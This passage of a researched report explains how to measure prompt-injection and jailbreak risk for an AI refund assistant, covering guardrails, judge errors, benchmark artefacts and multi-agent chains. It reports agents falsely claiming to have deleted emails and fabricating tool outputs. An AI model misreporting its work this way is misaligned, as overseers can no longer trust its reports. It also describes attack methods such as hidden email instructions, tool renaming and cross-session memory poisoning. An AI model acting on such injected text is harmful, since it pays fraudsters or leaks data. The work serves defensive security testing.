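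Guardrails that share a base model can still make different mistakes. Another test paired text and images that were harmless separately but dangerous in combination. The two OmniGuard models caught 5% and 8% of these cases, while the two GuardReasoner-Omni models, from the same Qwen family, caught 62% and 73%. Further training of the base model can evidently make a large difference to detection.

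Cunningham's team made the layers less alike by using a linear probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activations. They compared the probe with two external classifiers, which are separate language models. All three were trained on the same kind of data. On attempted jailbreaks, the two classifiers' scores correlated more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with the larger classifier's. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, although the probe takes almost no compute to run.

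A shop that rents its model cannot build a probe, but it could choose guardrails from different suppliers, or replace one with a fixed rule that a cleverly worded email cannot influence. It could also choose what each guardrail reads. McKenzie and colleagues deliberately kept the user's message from their output guardrail, so that text that fooled the input guardrail could not directly fool the output guardrail too. Anthropic, however, uses an exchange classifier because an answer can be impossible to judge without the question. The refund assistant's output guardrail could read the order and the delivery record instead of the email, which would give it context that the attacker did not write.

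A black-box tester cannot measure how often the guardrails fail together, because they see only the final result, which combines all the layers. To measure this, they would need each guardrail's verdict on the same emails.

### The strongest deployed classifiers

Anthropic has published some of the most extensive tests of guardrails in use. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues describe protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a second classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score and the classifier's. The probe can have many false positives because the exchanges it flags get a second check instead of a refusal.

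The team ran this system on a month of real traffic from December 2025 without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with the 0.38% that an earlier version refused. Anthropic's post about the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries. At that rate, the shop in the example would have about 5 honest emails flagged each month instead of 400.

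Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, which the paper defines as an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight.

One success is too few to show whether this system is more secure than the earlier two-stage version, in which attackers found five serious vulnerabilities in about 569,000 attempts. If the new system were equally vulnerable, there would still be a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, and accounting for the fact that they were not would make the comparison even less certain. Testing can also miss a vulnerability that exists. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak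 for the earlier version, but expert attackers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Fable 5's guardrails went through similar tests before its launch in June 2026. An external bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. The safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% because it includes justified interventions and is a share of sessions rather than queries. In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch and that the company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

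These results reveal little about refund emails, because the classifiers are designed to detect help with weapons, hacking and a few other dangers. Anthropic says that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers do not cover fraud and scams, though other classifiers cover some of these. It says they also do not cover attempts to extract an application's instructions, so they would not have helped the chatbot team that NVISO describes. A shop that builds on a well-guarded model still has to test its own guardrails against its own risks.

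### What imperfect layers cost an attacker

McKenzie and colleagues report that an attack designed to defeat layered safeguards succeeded on 71% of a set of especially harmful requests, while an ordinary attack succeeded on none. Anthropic acknowledges that it is probably impossible to make a model immune to jailbreaks. It argues that guardrails make attacks slow and expensive enough for the company to detect and stop them before they are widely used.

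Events in June provide some support for this. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend access. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, though it acknowledges that the new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic considers the bypass minor because the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do.

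Some outside evidence supports the same conclusion. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026), written for the bug-bounty company 0DIN, reports how many known jailbreaks worked against successive Claude models: 130 for Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because the suspension cut the test short. The tests also covered only known jailbreaks, which a developer has had the best chance to block.

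Whether making attacks harder is enough depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Someone seeking help with a weapon may persist for months and only needs to succeed once. A refund fraudster has a smaller budget. Suppose the shop suspends an account after three flagged emails. If the guardrails are independent, each account has a 1.9% chance of getting a refund before it is suspended, so the fraudster needs an average of 53 accounts, each with a real order, to get one refund. If the guardrails always miss the same emails as each other, the average falls to 16. Both averages assume that the verdicts are random on each attempt. A fraudster who finds an email that the guardrails miss every time needs only one account and about 20 attempts.

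## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

The calculations so far assume that the tester knows which trials ended in a refund. A black-box tester sees only the assistant's reply, which can be misleading. The assistant might say a refund is on its way without having called the refund tool, or it might issue a refund without mentioning it. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a trial succeeded, and its mistakes affect the measured success rate.

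### Why a reply is poor evidence

The invented evidence Selvi warns about may be a made-up list of instructions, or details about something the attacker mentioned that doesn't exist. A tester who has the real instructions can spot invented ones. Without them, the tester can repeat the attack in separate conversations and check whether the text stays the same. *Just Ask* (2026), which relies partly on such consistency, found a semantic similarity of 0.89 between the instructions it extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast and those the developer, xAI, had published. This is encouraging, but a model could also invent the same plausible text every time.

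Agents can also report actions they never took. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a Gmail clean-up task in which Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In an Amazon return task, GLM 5.3 FlashX made up tool outputs and return numbers after its requests failed. In 679 (10.3%) of the user-reported failures studied in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), an agent misreported its own actions. The study collected failures, so this is not the rate at which agents misreport. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) points out that such claims can be checked against the agent's record of tool calls, but a black-box tester doesn't have that record.

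A jailbreak may stop a model from refusing but still produce nothing harmful, because the answer is incoherent or too vague to use. Whether that counts as a success depends on the definition. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, counted an answer as harmful if it was an attempt to comply, even if its instructions would not work. Other researchers require a specific and convincing answer. Two judges using different definitions can therefore disagree about an answer without either making a mistake.

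### Kinds of judge

| Judge | What it examines | Typical weakness | Can a black-box tester use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | Certain phrases in the reply | Ignores meaning | Yes |
| Trained classifier | The reply, usually with the request | Unreliable on text unlike its training data | Yes |
| Language model with written criteria | The reply and any other evidence supplied | Depends on the model, the criteria and the order of the evidence | Yes |
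| Person | The same | Slow and expensive | Yes |
| Check on a real effect | A payment, a message or a planted secret | Misses effects it was not designed to detect | Only if the effect reaches the tester |

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested one trained classifier and three small language models on 596 answers to harmful requests. Three people had labelled each answer, and their majority vote served as the truth. By that standard, about 45% of the answers were real successes. Gao's figures imply the following false positive rates and measured success rates:

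| Judge | Real successes detected | False positive rate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 1% | 3% |

The figures in the last column differ so much that they might seem to describe four different systems. Gao did not tune the instructions given to the language models, which may explain some of their misses. Larger models can do much better. In *DoubtProbe* (2026), GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with the majority vote of three experts at a rate of 0.983, close to the experts' agreement with each other (0.991).

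A judge that does well on one set of answers may do badly on another. The HarmBench classifier was right about 90% of the time in Gao's test, which used the set of answers built to validate it. Schwinn and colleagues tested it and three other safety judges against 6,642 human labels of answers produced by attacks, and the judges did little better than chance. On one model's answers to plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time. This test was harder because people had labelled only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because for some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

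Testers can avoid interpreting the reply by checking for a real effect. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a random 16-character string in each model's instructions and counted a success only if the exact string appeared in a response. A model that makes up instructions has practically no chance of guessing the string. The check misses leaks in which the model encodes the string or reveals only part of it. If the shop planted such a string in the refund assistant's instructions, a tester could prove a leak without seeing the rest of the instructions.

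To check whether an attack produced a refund, the tester can pose as a customer and watch their own bank account, although a payment may take days to arrive. They can also check whether private data reaches a mailbox they control. They would not see a refund paid to someone else, or a refund request that the shop's code rejected. The shop's payment ledger would settle most of these cases, but a tester who can read it is no longer doing purely black-box testing.

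### How a judge's errors change the measured rate

Let *α* be the true share of trials that succeed. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge detects, and FPR is its false positive rate. The judge can record a success in two ways. It may detect a real one, which happens in a share TPR × *α* of all trials, or it may mistake a failure for a success, which happens in a share FPR × (1 − *α*). The expected measured rate is the sum:

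measured rate = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable systems can get different scores. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. One system nevertheless scores 46% and the other 60%. This happens if the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems:

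- On the first system, it detects 76% of successes and has a false positive rate of 16%, so the measured rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%.
- On the second, it detects 90% and has a false positive rate of 30%, so the measured rate is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60%.

The numbers are hypothetical, but judges' error rates do vary between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful answer but rarely made this mistake with other models. Error rates can also vary between attacks, since some attacks cause garbled answers that judges tend to misread.

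False positives distort the measured success rate most when real successes are rare. The white-text email succeeds against the guarded refund assistant in 0.45% of trials, so 665 trials should produce about 3 real refunds. Suppose a language model judges the replies and detects every real refund, but also flags 1% of the trials without one, or about 7 trials. About 7 of the 10 reported refunds are then false, and the measured rate is 1.4%, three times the true rate. Even if the assistant never paid a wrongful refund, this judge would report at least one in 99.9% of tests of this size.

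The shop can easily check whether the 10 flagged orders were really refunded by looking them up in its payment records. Refunds that the judge missed are harder to find, because they are among more than 600 unflagged trials. If the judge detects only 80% of real refunds, the tester needs 831 trials instead of 665 for a 95% chance of detecting at least one.

With known error rates, the tester can also rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

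*α* = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With the figures above, this gives 0.45% again. But if the judge's false positive rate were 1.4%, the same measured rate would imply a true rate of about 0.05%. The tester would need people to label thousands of failed trials to distinguish reliably between false positive rates of 1% and 1.4%.

Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged trials that are real successes. But precision depends on how common successes are. A judge that detects every success and has a 1% false positive rate has a precision of 99% on a set like Gao's, where 45% of answers are successes, but only 31% in the refund test. A precision figure from a public test set could therefore be badly misleading for the shop.

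### False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts

Each extra attempt under ASR@N gives the attack another chance to succeed and the judge another chance to mistake a failure for a success. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *K* failed attempts is 1 − (1 − FPR)^*K*, where FPR is the judge's false positive rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives the example of a judge with a 1% false positive rate and 50 attempts per goal. Such a judge would wrongly count about 39.5% of goals as achieved even if every attempt failed.

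Schwinn and colleagues found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that makes random changes to a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. In one of their comparisons, it had the highest success rate before they corrected for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each goal instead of stopping at the first. This helps if the false alarms are unrelated, but it helps less if the judge keeps making the same mistake about similar answers.

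### One set of attacks, three judges

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an October 2026 study by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, compared judges across eight jailbreak methods and 50 harmful requests. The targets were three small open models: Llama 2-7B and Vicuna-7B, both from 2023, and Qwen3-8B, from 2025. They have 7 to 8 billion parameters. The study used three judges:

- A keyword rule counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success.
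- A trained classifier gave each answer a risk score and counted scores above 0.5.
- Qwen3-30B, a larger language model, checked whether the answer was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was.

The three judges' results differed most for attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The keyword rule counted 144 of 150 cases as successes (96.0%), the classifier 94 (62.7%) and Qwen3-30B only 4 (2.7%). These attacks ranked first of the eight under the keyword rule and the classifier, and last under Qwen3-30B. The researchers read the Vicuna answers they had selected for the classifier and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains no refusal phrase, but it doesn't help anyone carry out the request.

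Qwen3-30B was not always the strictest judge. For an attack that wraps requests in fictional scenarios, it counted 37.3% of cases as successes, while the classifier counted none. The study had no human labels for the individual answers, so it could not measure how often each judge was wrong.

In a second experiment, the researchers sent Llama 2-7B the same 50 requests 100 times each, without any jailbreak. The model's success rate had been 0% under all three judges with one attempt per request. With 100 attempts, it was 100% under the keyword rule, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3-30B. Some of the answers that passed the keyword rule were incoherent text containing words from the request. After reading answers themselves, the researchers put the rate at roughly 42%, though they describe this estimate as informal and subjective.

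So repetition seems to have exposed both real failures and false alarms. The exact percentages are less informative because nobody had validated Qwen3-30B as a judge for this task, and some of the attacks also used it to write or select prompts. The researchers also did not repeat the full experiment, and newer or larger models may behave differently.

### When the score changes but the threat does not

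A score can be misleading even when the judge makes no mistakes, because incidental details of a test can change what an agent does. Two studies from late 2026 measured this effect with Agent Security Bench, a public test in which an agent has access to a harmful tool alongside ordinary ones. The score is how often an injected instruction makes the agent use the harmful tool.

*Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) renamed the harmful tools, changing "DNSPoisoning" to "DNSConfiguration", for example. The attacker's goal and the scoring rule stayed the same, but the attack success rate rose from 36.7% to 48.3% for GPT-5-mini and from 20.9% to 34.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. An attacker who controls a tool can choose its name, so the original names probably made these models look safer than they were.

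On a second benchmark, MCPTox, the researchers did the opposite and gave threatening names to neutrally named tools. The success rate fell by 11.0 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 4.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The threatening words themselves may explain little of the drop for GPT-5-mini, because neutral names of similar length and format lowered its rate by 8.5 points. On a third benchmark, AgentDojo, threatening names made almost no difference to the one model tested, GPT-4o-mini.

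The study also shows that the measured success rate depends on the definition of success. Agent Security Bench counts an attack as successful once the agent calls the harmful tool, even if the agent also refuses. GPT-5-mini's original rate was 47.6% by that rule and 36.7% when Karamchandani and colleagues excluded runs that contained a refusal. The first definition suits a tool that causes harm as soon as the agent calls it, such as the refund tool.

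Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, found that verdicts can depend on details unrelated to the attack. Agent Security Bench is written in Python, which uses a random number called a hash seed when it stores certain collections. In this benchmark, the seed affects the order in which the agent sees its tools. With everything else fixed, runs with the same seed gave identical results, but changing the seed changed up to 17% of an agent's 400 verdicts. The overall success rate moved by at most 5 percentage points because many of the changes cancelled out.

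Sorting the tools alphabetically makes their order consistent but not neutral. The names of the harmful tools begin with capital letters, which Python sorts before lower-case ones, so the harmful tool always comes first. Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 193 of 400 cases with this order and 118 with the reverse. That 18.8-point difference is far larger than most defence effects in the benchmark's original paper, which had a median of 2.75 points.

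These results come from open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The researchers could not isolate the effect of the seed for two Gemini models they reached through Google's commercial service, because identical reruns changed 8.1% of verdicts for one model and 13.8% for the other.

The order of evidence also affects language models that act as judges. Bounite and Iklassov asked seven models whether to allow 98 proposed agent actions, presenting the same evidence in different orders. The most stable judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed its decision on 7% of the actions, and the other six changed theirs on 17% to 91%. A judge that reads the records of a refund trial could have the same weakness.

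A tester who attacks the shop's live assistant at least tests it with the same tool names and tool order it has when it processes customers' emails. A test copy should keep both unchanged. A public benchmark score for the underlying model is a weaker guide, because the benchmark's tools have different names and may appear in a different order.

### Trials that tested nothing

A broken system can also be scored as secure. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's runs, the model server rejected all 400 requests because of a formatting problem, and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%. They recommend a third verdict, "inconclusive", for trials that fail for reasons unrelated to security. If technical errors ended 100 of the refund tester's 665 trials, the chance of seeing at least one refund would fall from 95% to 92%.

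An agent can also appear secure because it has stopped doing its job. One defence in the same study, a warning added to the task, lowered the attack success rate against Mistral-Nemo-12B by about 25 percentage points. Of the 110 attacks the warning stopped in one comparison, 76 ended without the agent calling any tool.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026), a joint study by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, dealt with a similar problem. It tested agents on 12 tasks, such as processing refund requests, with no attackers involved. To decide whether an agent had leaked a password by email, the judge inspected the tool call that sent the email, because the agent's final reply might not mention the leak. If the agent never sent an email, the judge marked the question "NA" instead of a pass. The researchers also tracked how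 often this happened, since an agent that rarely reaches the risky step can otherwise get a high safety score.

A black-box tester usually cannot see which step the refund assistant reached, but can check how it handled the emails from honest customers that test the guardrails for false positives. If the assistant pays none of the valid claims, its refusal to pay the attacker is little evidence that it is secure.

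## Chains of agents and the cost of checking them

So far, a single model has read the refund emails and called the refund tool. Suppose the shop divides this work among three agents. A reader writes a short summary of each email. A planner decides what to do based on the summary and writes a task for a payments agent, the only one that can use the refund tool. One guardrail still checks the incoming email, and the other still checks the refund request. In a multi-agent chain like this, a failed attack has more possible causes, and each trial takes longer to run and check.

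### What can happen at a hand-off

The white text reaches the reader with the rest of the email. Its fate then depends on the summary:

- The reader may drop the instruction. A summary such as "customer complains about a late parcel" contains nothing to obey.
- It may alter the instruction. "Customer asks for a £40 refund" turns a hidden command into an ordinary request, which the planner can check against the refund policy.
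- It may store the instruction. If the reader keeps notes on each customer, the instruction may have no effect until that customer's next email.
- It may give the instruction more authority. "A £40 refund is due on this order" presents the attacker's demand as the reader's own finding, and a planner that never sees the email cannot tell that an outsider wrote it.

The planner can do the same things to the summary. At the end of the chain, the customer gets a reply and perhaps a refund. The reply may be identical whether the reader dropped the instruction or the payments agent received and ignored it.

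The number of possible paths grows quickly with the length of the chain. If each of four agents can drop the instruction, alter it or pass it on unchanged, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Only 31 of these would be distinct if a dropped instruction never came back, but it can come back if a later agent opens the original email.

Loops, memory and parallel work add many more paths. If the last two of the four agents can repeat their steps as a pair up to three times, the total rises from 81 to 66,420. If each of the last ten emails may or may not have left a note, the memory could be in any of 1,024 states when the next email arrives. Two agents that work at the same time and take three steps each can interleave their steps in 20 ways, and the order matters if they share notes.

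A tester does not need to try every path, because many lead to the same result, but there is no agreed way to decide how many are enough. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that agent testing has no widely accepted measure of coverage for delegation, tool use or memory. It also notes that many failures are visible only in the trajectory (the step-by-step record of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results), which a black-box tester does not have.

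### How hand-offs weaken an attack

In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) put a random marker in each injected instruction and tracked the markers through 950 runs with five models to find out where the instructions disappear. In the scenario most like the refund chain, one agent wrote a summary of a poisoned web page to shared memory. A second agent read the summary and sent a report by email. The attack succeeded if the marker appeared in an outgoing message.

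| Model | Runs | Marker reached the summary | Marker reached an outgoing message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Every marker that reached the summary also appeared in the outgoing messages, so the second agent provided no protection in these runs. A tester who saw only the outgoing messages could not have known this, and with the Claude models might have credited the second agent with resisting attacks it never received.

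The samples are small, and this method would count an attack as failed if a summary dropped the marker but kept the instruction. The results also varied with how the instructions reached the model. DeepSeek Chat followed them in 0 of 24 runs when Wang had placed them in its memory beforehand, and in 8 of 8 runs when they arrived in a tool's output.

A chain of agents can also weaken the influence of text that contains no command. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, asked chains of three agents whether Taiwanese officials should be recalled from office in 32 real cases from 2025. All the agents saw the same official evidence, but only the first saw ten slanted social media comments. The comments shifted its position by 0.171 on a scale from −1 to +1. The shift was 0.105 at the second agent and 0.078 at the third, 54% smaller than at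 the first.

The later agents seem to have corrected the positions they received towards their own reading of the evidence. When an agent received a position that differed from the one it would have reached from the evidence alone, it changed that position 42% of the time. The refund chain would get this kind of protection only if the planner could look up the order and delivery record itself, because otherwise it would have nothing to compare the reader's summary with.

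When the agents passed on only a position and a confidence score, without reasons, the average drift at the later agents fell from 0.097 to 0.021. Reading the explanations would not have exposed the attack, because only 4.9% of the first agent's explanations repeated a claim from the comments. But Hsu and colleagues studied persuasion on one political topic, and an injected command may fade faster or slower.

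*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies attacks that spread through agents' memories and the documents they write. Agents summarise, paraphrase or omit parts of the attack text, so it degrades at every step. But the attacker can arrange for an outside service to restore the full text along the way, so the agents need to preserve much less of it.

For the refund example, suppose the reader and the planner each pass the instruction on half the time, and the payments agent obeys it in 5% of the cases where it arrives. If all the stages are independent and each guardrail still misses 30% of attacks, the success rate is

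0.30 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.001125, or about 0.11%

This is a quarter of the single assistant's 0.45%.

### How hand-offs add authority

The calculation assumes that the payments agent is no more likely to follow an instruction in the planner's task than the single assistant was to follow one in a customer's email. That may be too optimistic, since the payments agent's job is to carry out the planner's tasks. If it followed such instructions 90% of the time, the success rate would be 2.0%, more than four times the single assistant's, even though the hand-offs would still lose three-quarters of the instructions.

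*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that injections carried in messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. Filters on user input never inspect these messages. In the refund chain, for example, the input guardrail checks the email but not the reader's summary. Injections through responses from outside services succeeded more often in the same work, at 44%.

In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) looked for similar problems in three commercial models, using black-box access, and in a small model run locally. Schwarz describes 41 risk patterns and concludes that models often treat text from an earlier processing stage as authorised without checking it. For example, a model may follow an instruction in text that another program extracted from an image.

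The evidence about real chains is indirect because Schwarz simulated the earlier stages. The study gave the model text that a text-extraction program would plausibly have produced from an image, rather than running such a program. No model could call a tool, and the study did not test some patterns that require several connected components. The results therefore show how a model responds to text that reaches it, but not how often such text would reach it.

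Cost also limited the study. Schwarz generally ran 100 trials per model for single-turn experiments but only 50 for multi-turn ones. That was enough to show a pattern exists. But if all 50 trials fail, a success rate of up to 5.8% remains plausible, which is about 50 times the refund chain's 0.11%.

### What it costs to test one wording

At a success rate of 0.1125%, the repeat-count formula gives about 2,660 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one refund. Suppose each trial costs $0.40 in model fees and takes 90 seconds. The test then costs about $1,065 and takes about 67 hours if the trials run one after another. Running ten copies of the chain at once would cut the time to under seven hours, but the fees would stay the same.

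This pays for testing only one wording of the email. Testing twenty wordings as thoroughly would cost about $21,000 and take eight weeks of continuous running. The estimate is also sensitive to the invented hand-off rates. If both hand-offs always passed the instruction on, the tester would need 665 trials, costing $266. If each passed it on 15% of the time, the tester would need about 29,600 trials, costing about $11,800.

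Besides setting up a new order and customer account for each trial, the tester or the shop must now clear the reader's notes and any messages still waiting between agents. If this takes 30 seconds per trial, it adds 22 hours. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, uses a thorough procedure. It starts every trial in a new container, an isolated copy of the software environment, and limits spending and the number of turns. The benchmark logs every action and, when the agent stops, freezes the container, checks its final state, and has a language model read the entire log.

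If the shop provides logs, a person or a model has to read them. A person who spent five minutes on each of the 2,660 trials would need about 222 hours. Models read faster. Huo and colleagues note that the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens. Reading 2,660 logs of that length would cost about $53, far less than the trials, at the price of $0.20 per million input tokens that *SecProbe* (2026) gives for the small model GPT-5.6-Luna.

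Checking agents can cost more than running them if the checking uses several language models as judges, or more expensive ones. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports spending $164 to record agent sessions and about $288 to have three language models judge them.

The illustrative $0.40 is low by the standards of published security evaluations:

- *SecProbe* estimates about $5,000, including a reserve, to run 353 coding-security tasks once with nine models and two agent programs. That is 6,354 attempts at about $0.79 each.
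- *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests how well agents find vulnerabilities in mobile apps, reports $6,973 and 373.5 hours for 500 runs. The median run cost $10.95 and took 37 minutes.

Running 2,660 trials would cost about $37,000 and take 83 days at the average cost and duration of a *MobileCybench* run. An agent that searches an app for vulnerabilities does far more work than one that answers an email, so testing the refund chain should be much cheaper. Still, the comparison shows why researchers often run each task only once or a few times.

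Published costs can also leave out much of the work. The costs reported in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) cover model fees and paid data services but exclude infrastructure, storage and the time analysts spend reviewing results. The study stops any run that exceeds its budget and counts it as a failure. In the refund test, such a run should count as inconclusive instead.

### Exposure and resistance

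An agent can resist an attack only if the attack reaches it. Researchers call this first condition exposure. In the refund example, the assumed rates imply the following outcomes for 2,662 trials, the exact number that the formula requires:

| What happened | Trials | What the tester sees |
|---|---|---|
| Input guardrail blocked the email | 1,863 | Stock reply |
| Reader dropped the instruction | 399 | Ordinary reply |
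| Planner dropped the instruction | 200 | Ordinary reply |
| Payments agent ignored the instruction | 190 | Ordinary reply |
| Output guardrail blocked the refund | 7 | Stock reply |
| Chain paid the refund | 3 | Refund |

The instruction reached the payments agent in only about 200 trials. The tester sees 789 ordinary replies and cannot tell which 190 of them came from trials where the payments agent received the instruction and did not follow it. This matters because if the shop changed the reader and planner so that they passed on every instruction, the success rate would quadruple to 0.45% even though the payments agent was no more vulnerable.

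*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was asked which meetings were scheduled for the week. When the calendar tool returned an injected instruction along with the schedule, the agent obeyed it. After the researchers moved the instruction to a contact list, the agent answered from the calendar and never opened the list. A test that recorded only the outcome would have counted this as a failed attack, even though the agent never saw the instruction.

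In *From Monoliths to Swarms* (August 2026), Malla and Siby compared single-agent and multi-agent systems and recorded exposure separately. They changed only the architecture, keeping the model, user task, tools and browser the same. The single agent had all the tools, while the multi-agent system had a dispatcher, a credential manager and five specialists that could delegate work to each other. The attacker controlled only web content.

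In the first attack, an email led to a shopping page that imitated another company's login form, and the attack succeeded if the user's real password reached the attacker. In the second, a forum post's false fix for a checkout error led agents to upload the user's session data to the attacker. The third made two agents delegate to each other until the system crashed, so it cannot work against a single agent. Each success rate in the table is based on 36 trials.

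| Model | Fake login, single agent | Fake login, multi-agent | False fix, single agent | False fix, multi-agent | Delegation loop, multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% | 50% |

The multi-agent system was much more vulnerable in two cases, GPT-5.4 with the fake login and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the false fix. Malla and Siby suggest that each agent sees only part of the context and tends to trust requests from the others. For example, the agent that uploaded the session data no longer had the information that the file was sensitive. Some of the other differences are small, such as the gap between 58% and 67% for GPT-5.4, which is only three trials and could easily be chance.

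The results for GPT-5.2 show why exposure matters. With the false fix, its multi-agent system looked safer than its single agent. But in the logs of the multi-agent systems built on the two GPT models, the researchers found that 22 of 26 failed attacks had failed because an agent wrongly concluded that it lacked a necessary tool. In some other trials, an agent summarised the forum post without opening it. Fixing these faults would make the system more useful and could also make it easier to attack.

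Across both architectures, the false fix succeeded in 61% of GPT-5.2's trials. In 21% of the trials, the agent neither reached the forum post nor warned the user, and the researchers labelled these inconclusive. The false fix succeeded in 77% of the trials in which the agent reached the post. For the fake login, the two rates were the same because the user's own request sent the agent to the page.

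Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% for the delegation loop because it never reached the second of the attack's two websites. In 92% of trials it warned the user, which Malla and Siby count as a successful defence. But in every trial without special security instructions, it had already told the first site its role in the system. The researchers think a subtler second step might have worked.

These figures cover four models and one arrangement of agents, and they combine runs with and without extra security instructions. They show that splitting up a task can increase risk, but they don't measure how risk changes as a chain gets longer.

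### Notes from other agents

*DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, September 2026) tested 14 models in simulated workplaces. Each agent worked alone in one condition and with a simulated user in the other. The user was usually an ordinary customer or member of staff rather than an attacker. Attacks succeeded in 26.9% of trials without a user and 41.1% of trials with one, with 1,960 trials in each condition.

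In the benchmark's closest match to the refund chain, a support agent reads notes from a collaborator, some of which ask for dangerous actions such as deleting logs or resetting a customer's access key. The attack success rate in these tasks rose from 4.3% without a user to 24.9% with one. For instructions hidden in retrieved emails, it barely changed (61.0% and 57.9%). A tester who ran the agent without a user would have missed most of the risk from collaborators' notes, but not the risk from poisoned emails.

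Aleksandrov and colleagues wrote the collaborator's notes in advance, so their results show how an agent responds to such a note, but not how often an agent under attack would write one. Adding the user also changed several things at once, including the length of the conversation, and the study doesn't separate their effects. The scores may also overstate the number of attacks that caused harm, because a run counts as a successful attack if the agent fails any of the task's requirements, and some tasks require it to complete legitimate work.

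The researchers ran each task five times. In a further experiment with nine of the models, agents passed a single run of the collaborator tasks 91.2% of the time on average, but their estimated chance of passing all five runs was 79.4%. Five runs would therefore reveal a failure in 20.6% of cases, compared with 8.8% for one run. If every case had the same failure rate, five runs would reveal a failure in 36.9% of cases, so failure rates evidently differ between cases.

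### Attacks that wait for a later session

An instruction can also carry over from one session to the next. Suppose hidden text in a customer's first email leads the reader to save a note that the courier lost the parcel. A week later, the customer sends an ordinary claim with no hidden text. The planner finds the note and approves a refund that neither email would have obtained alone.

*Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (Liao, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark for such attacks. In the benchmark, an agent completes one task, then begins a related one in a new session with the files from the first session but not the conversation. The attacker has tampered with two skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular job. The first skill plants something in the files,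 and the second leads the agent to use it.

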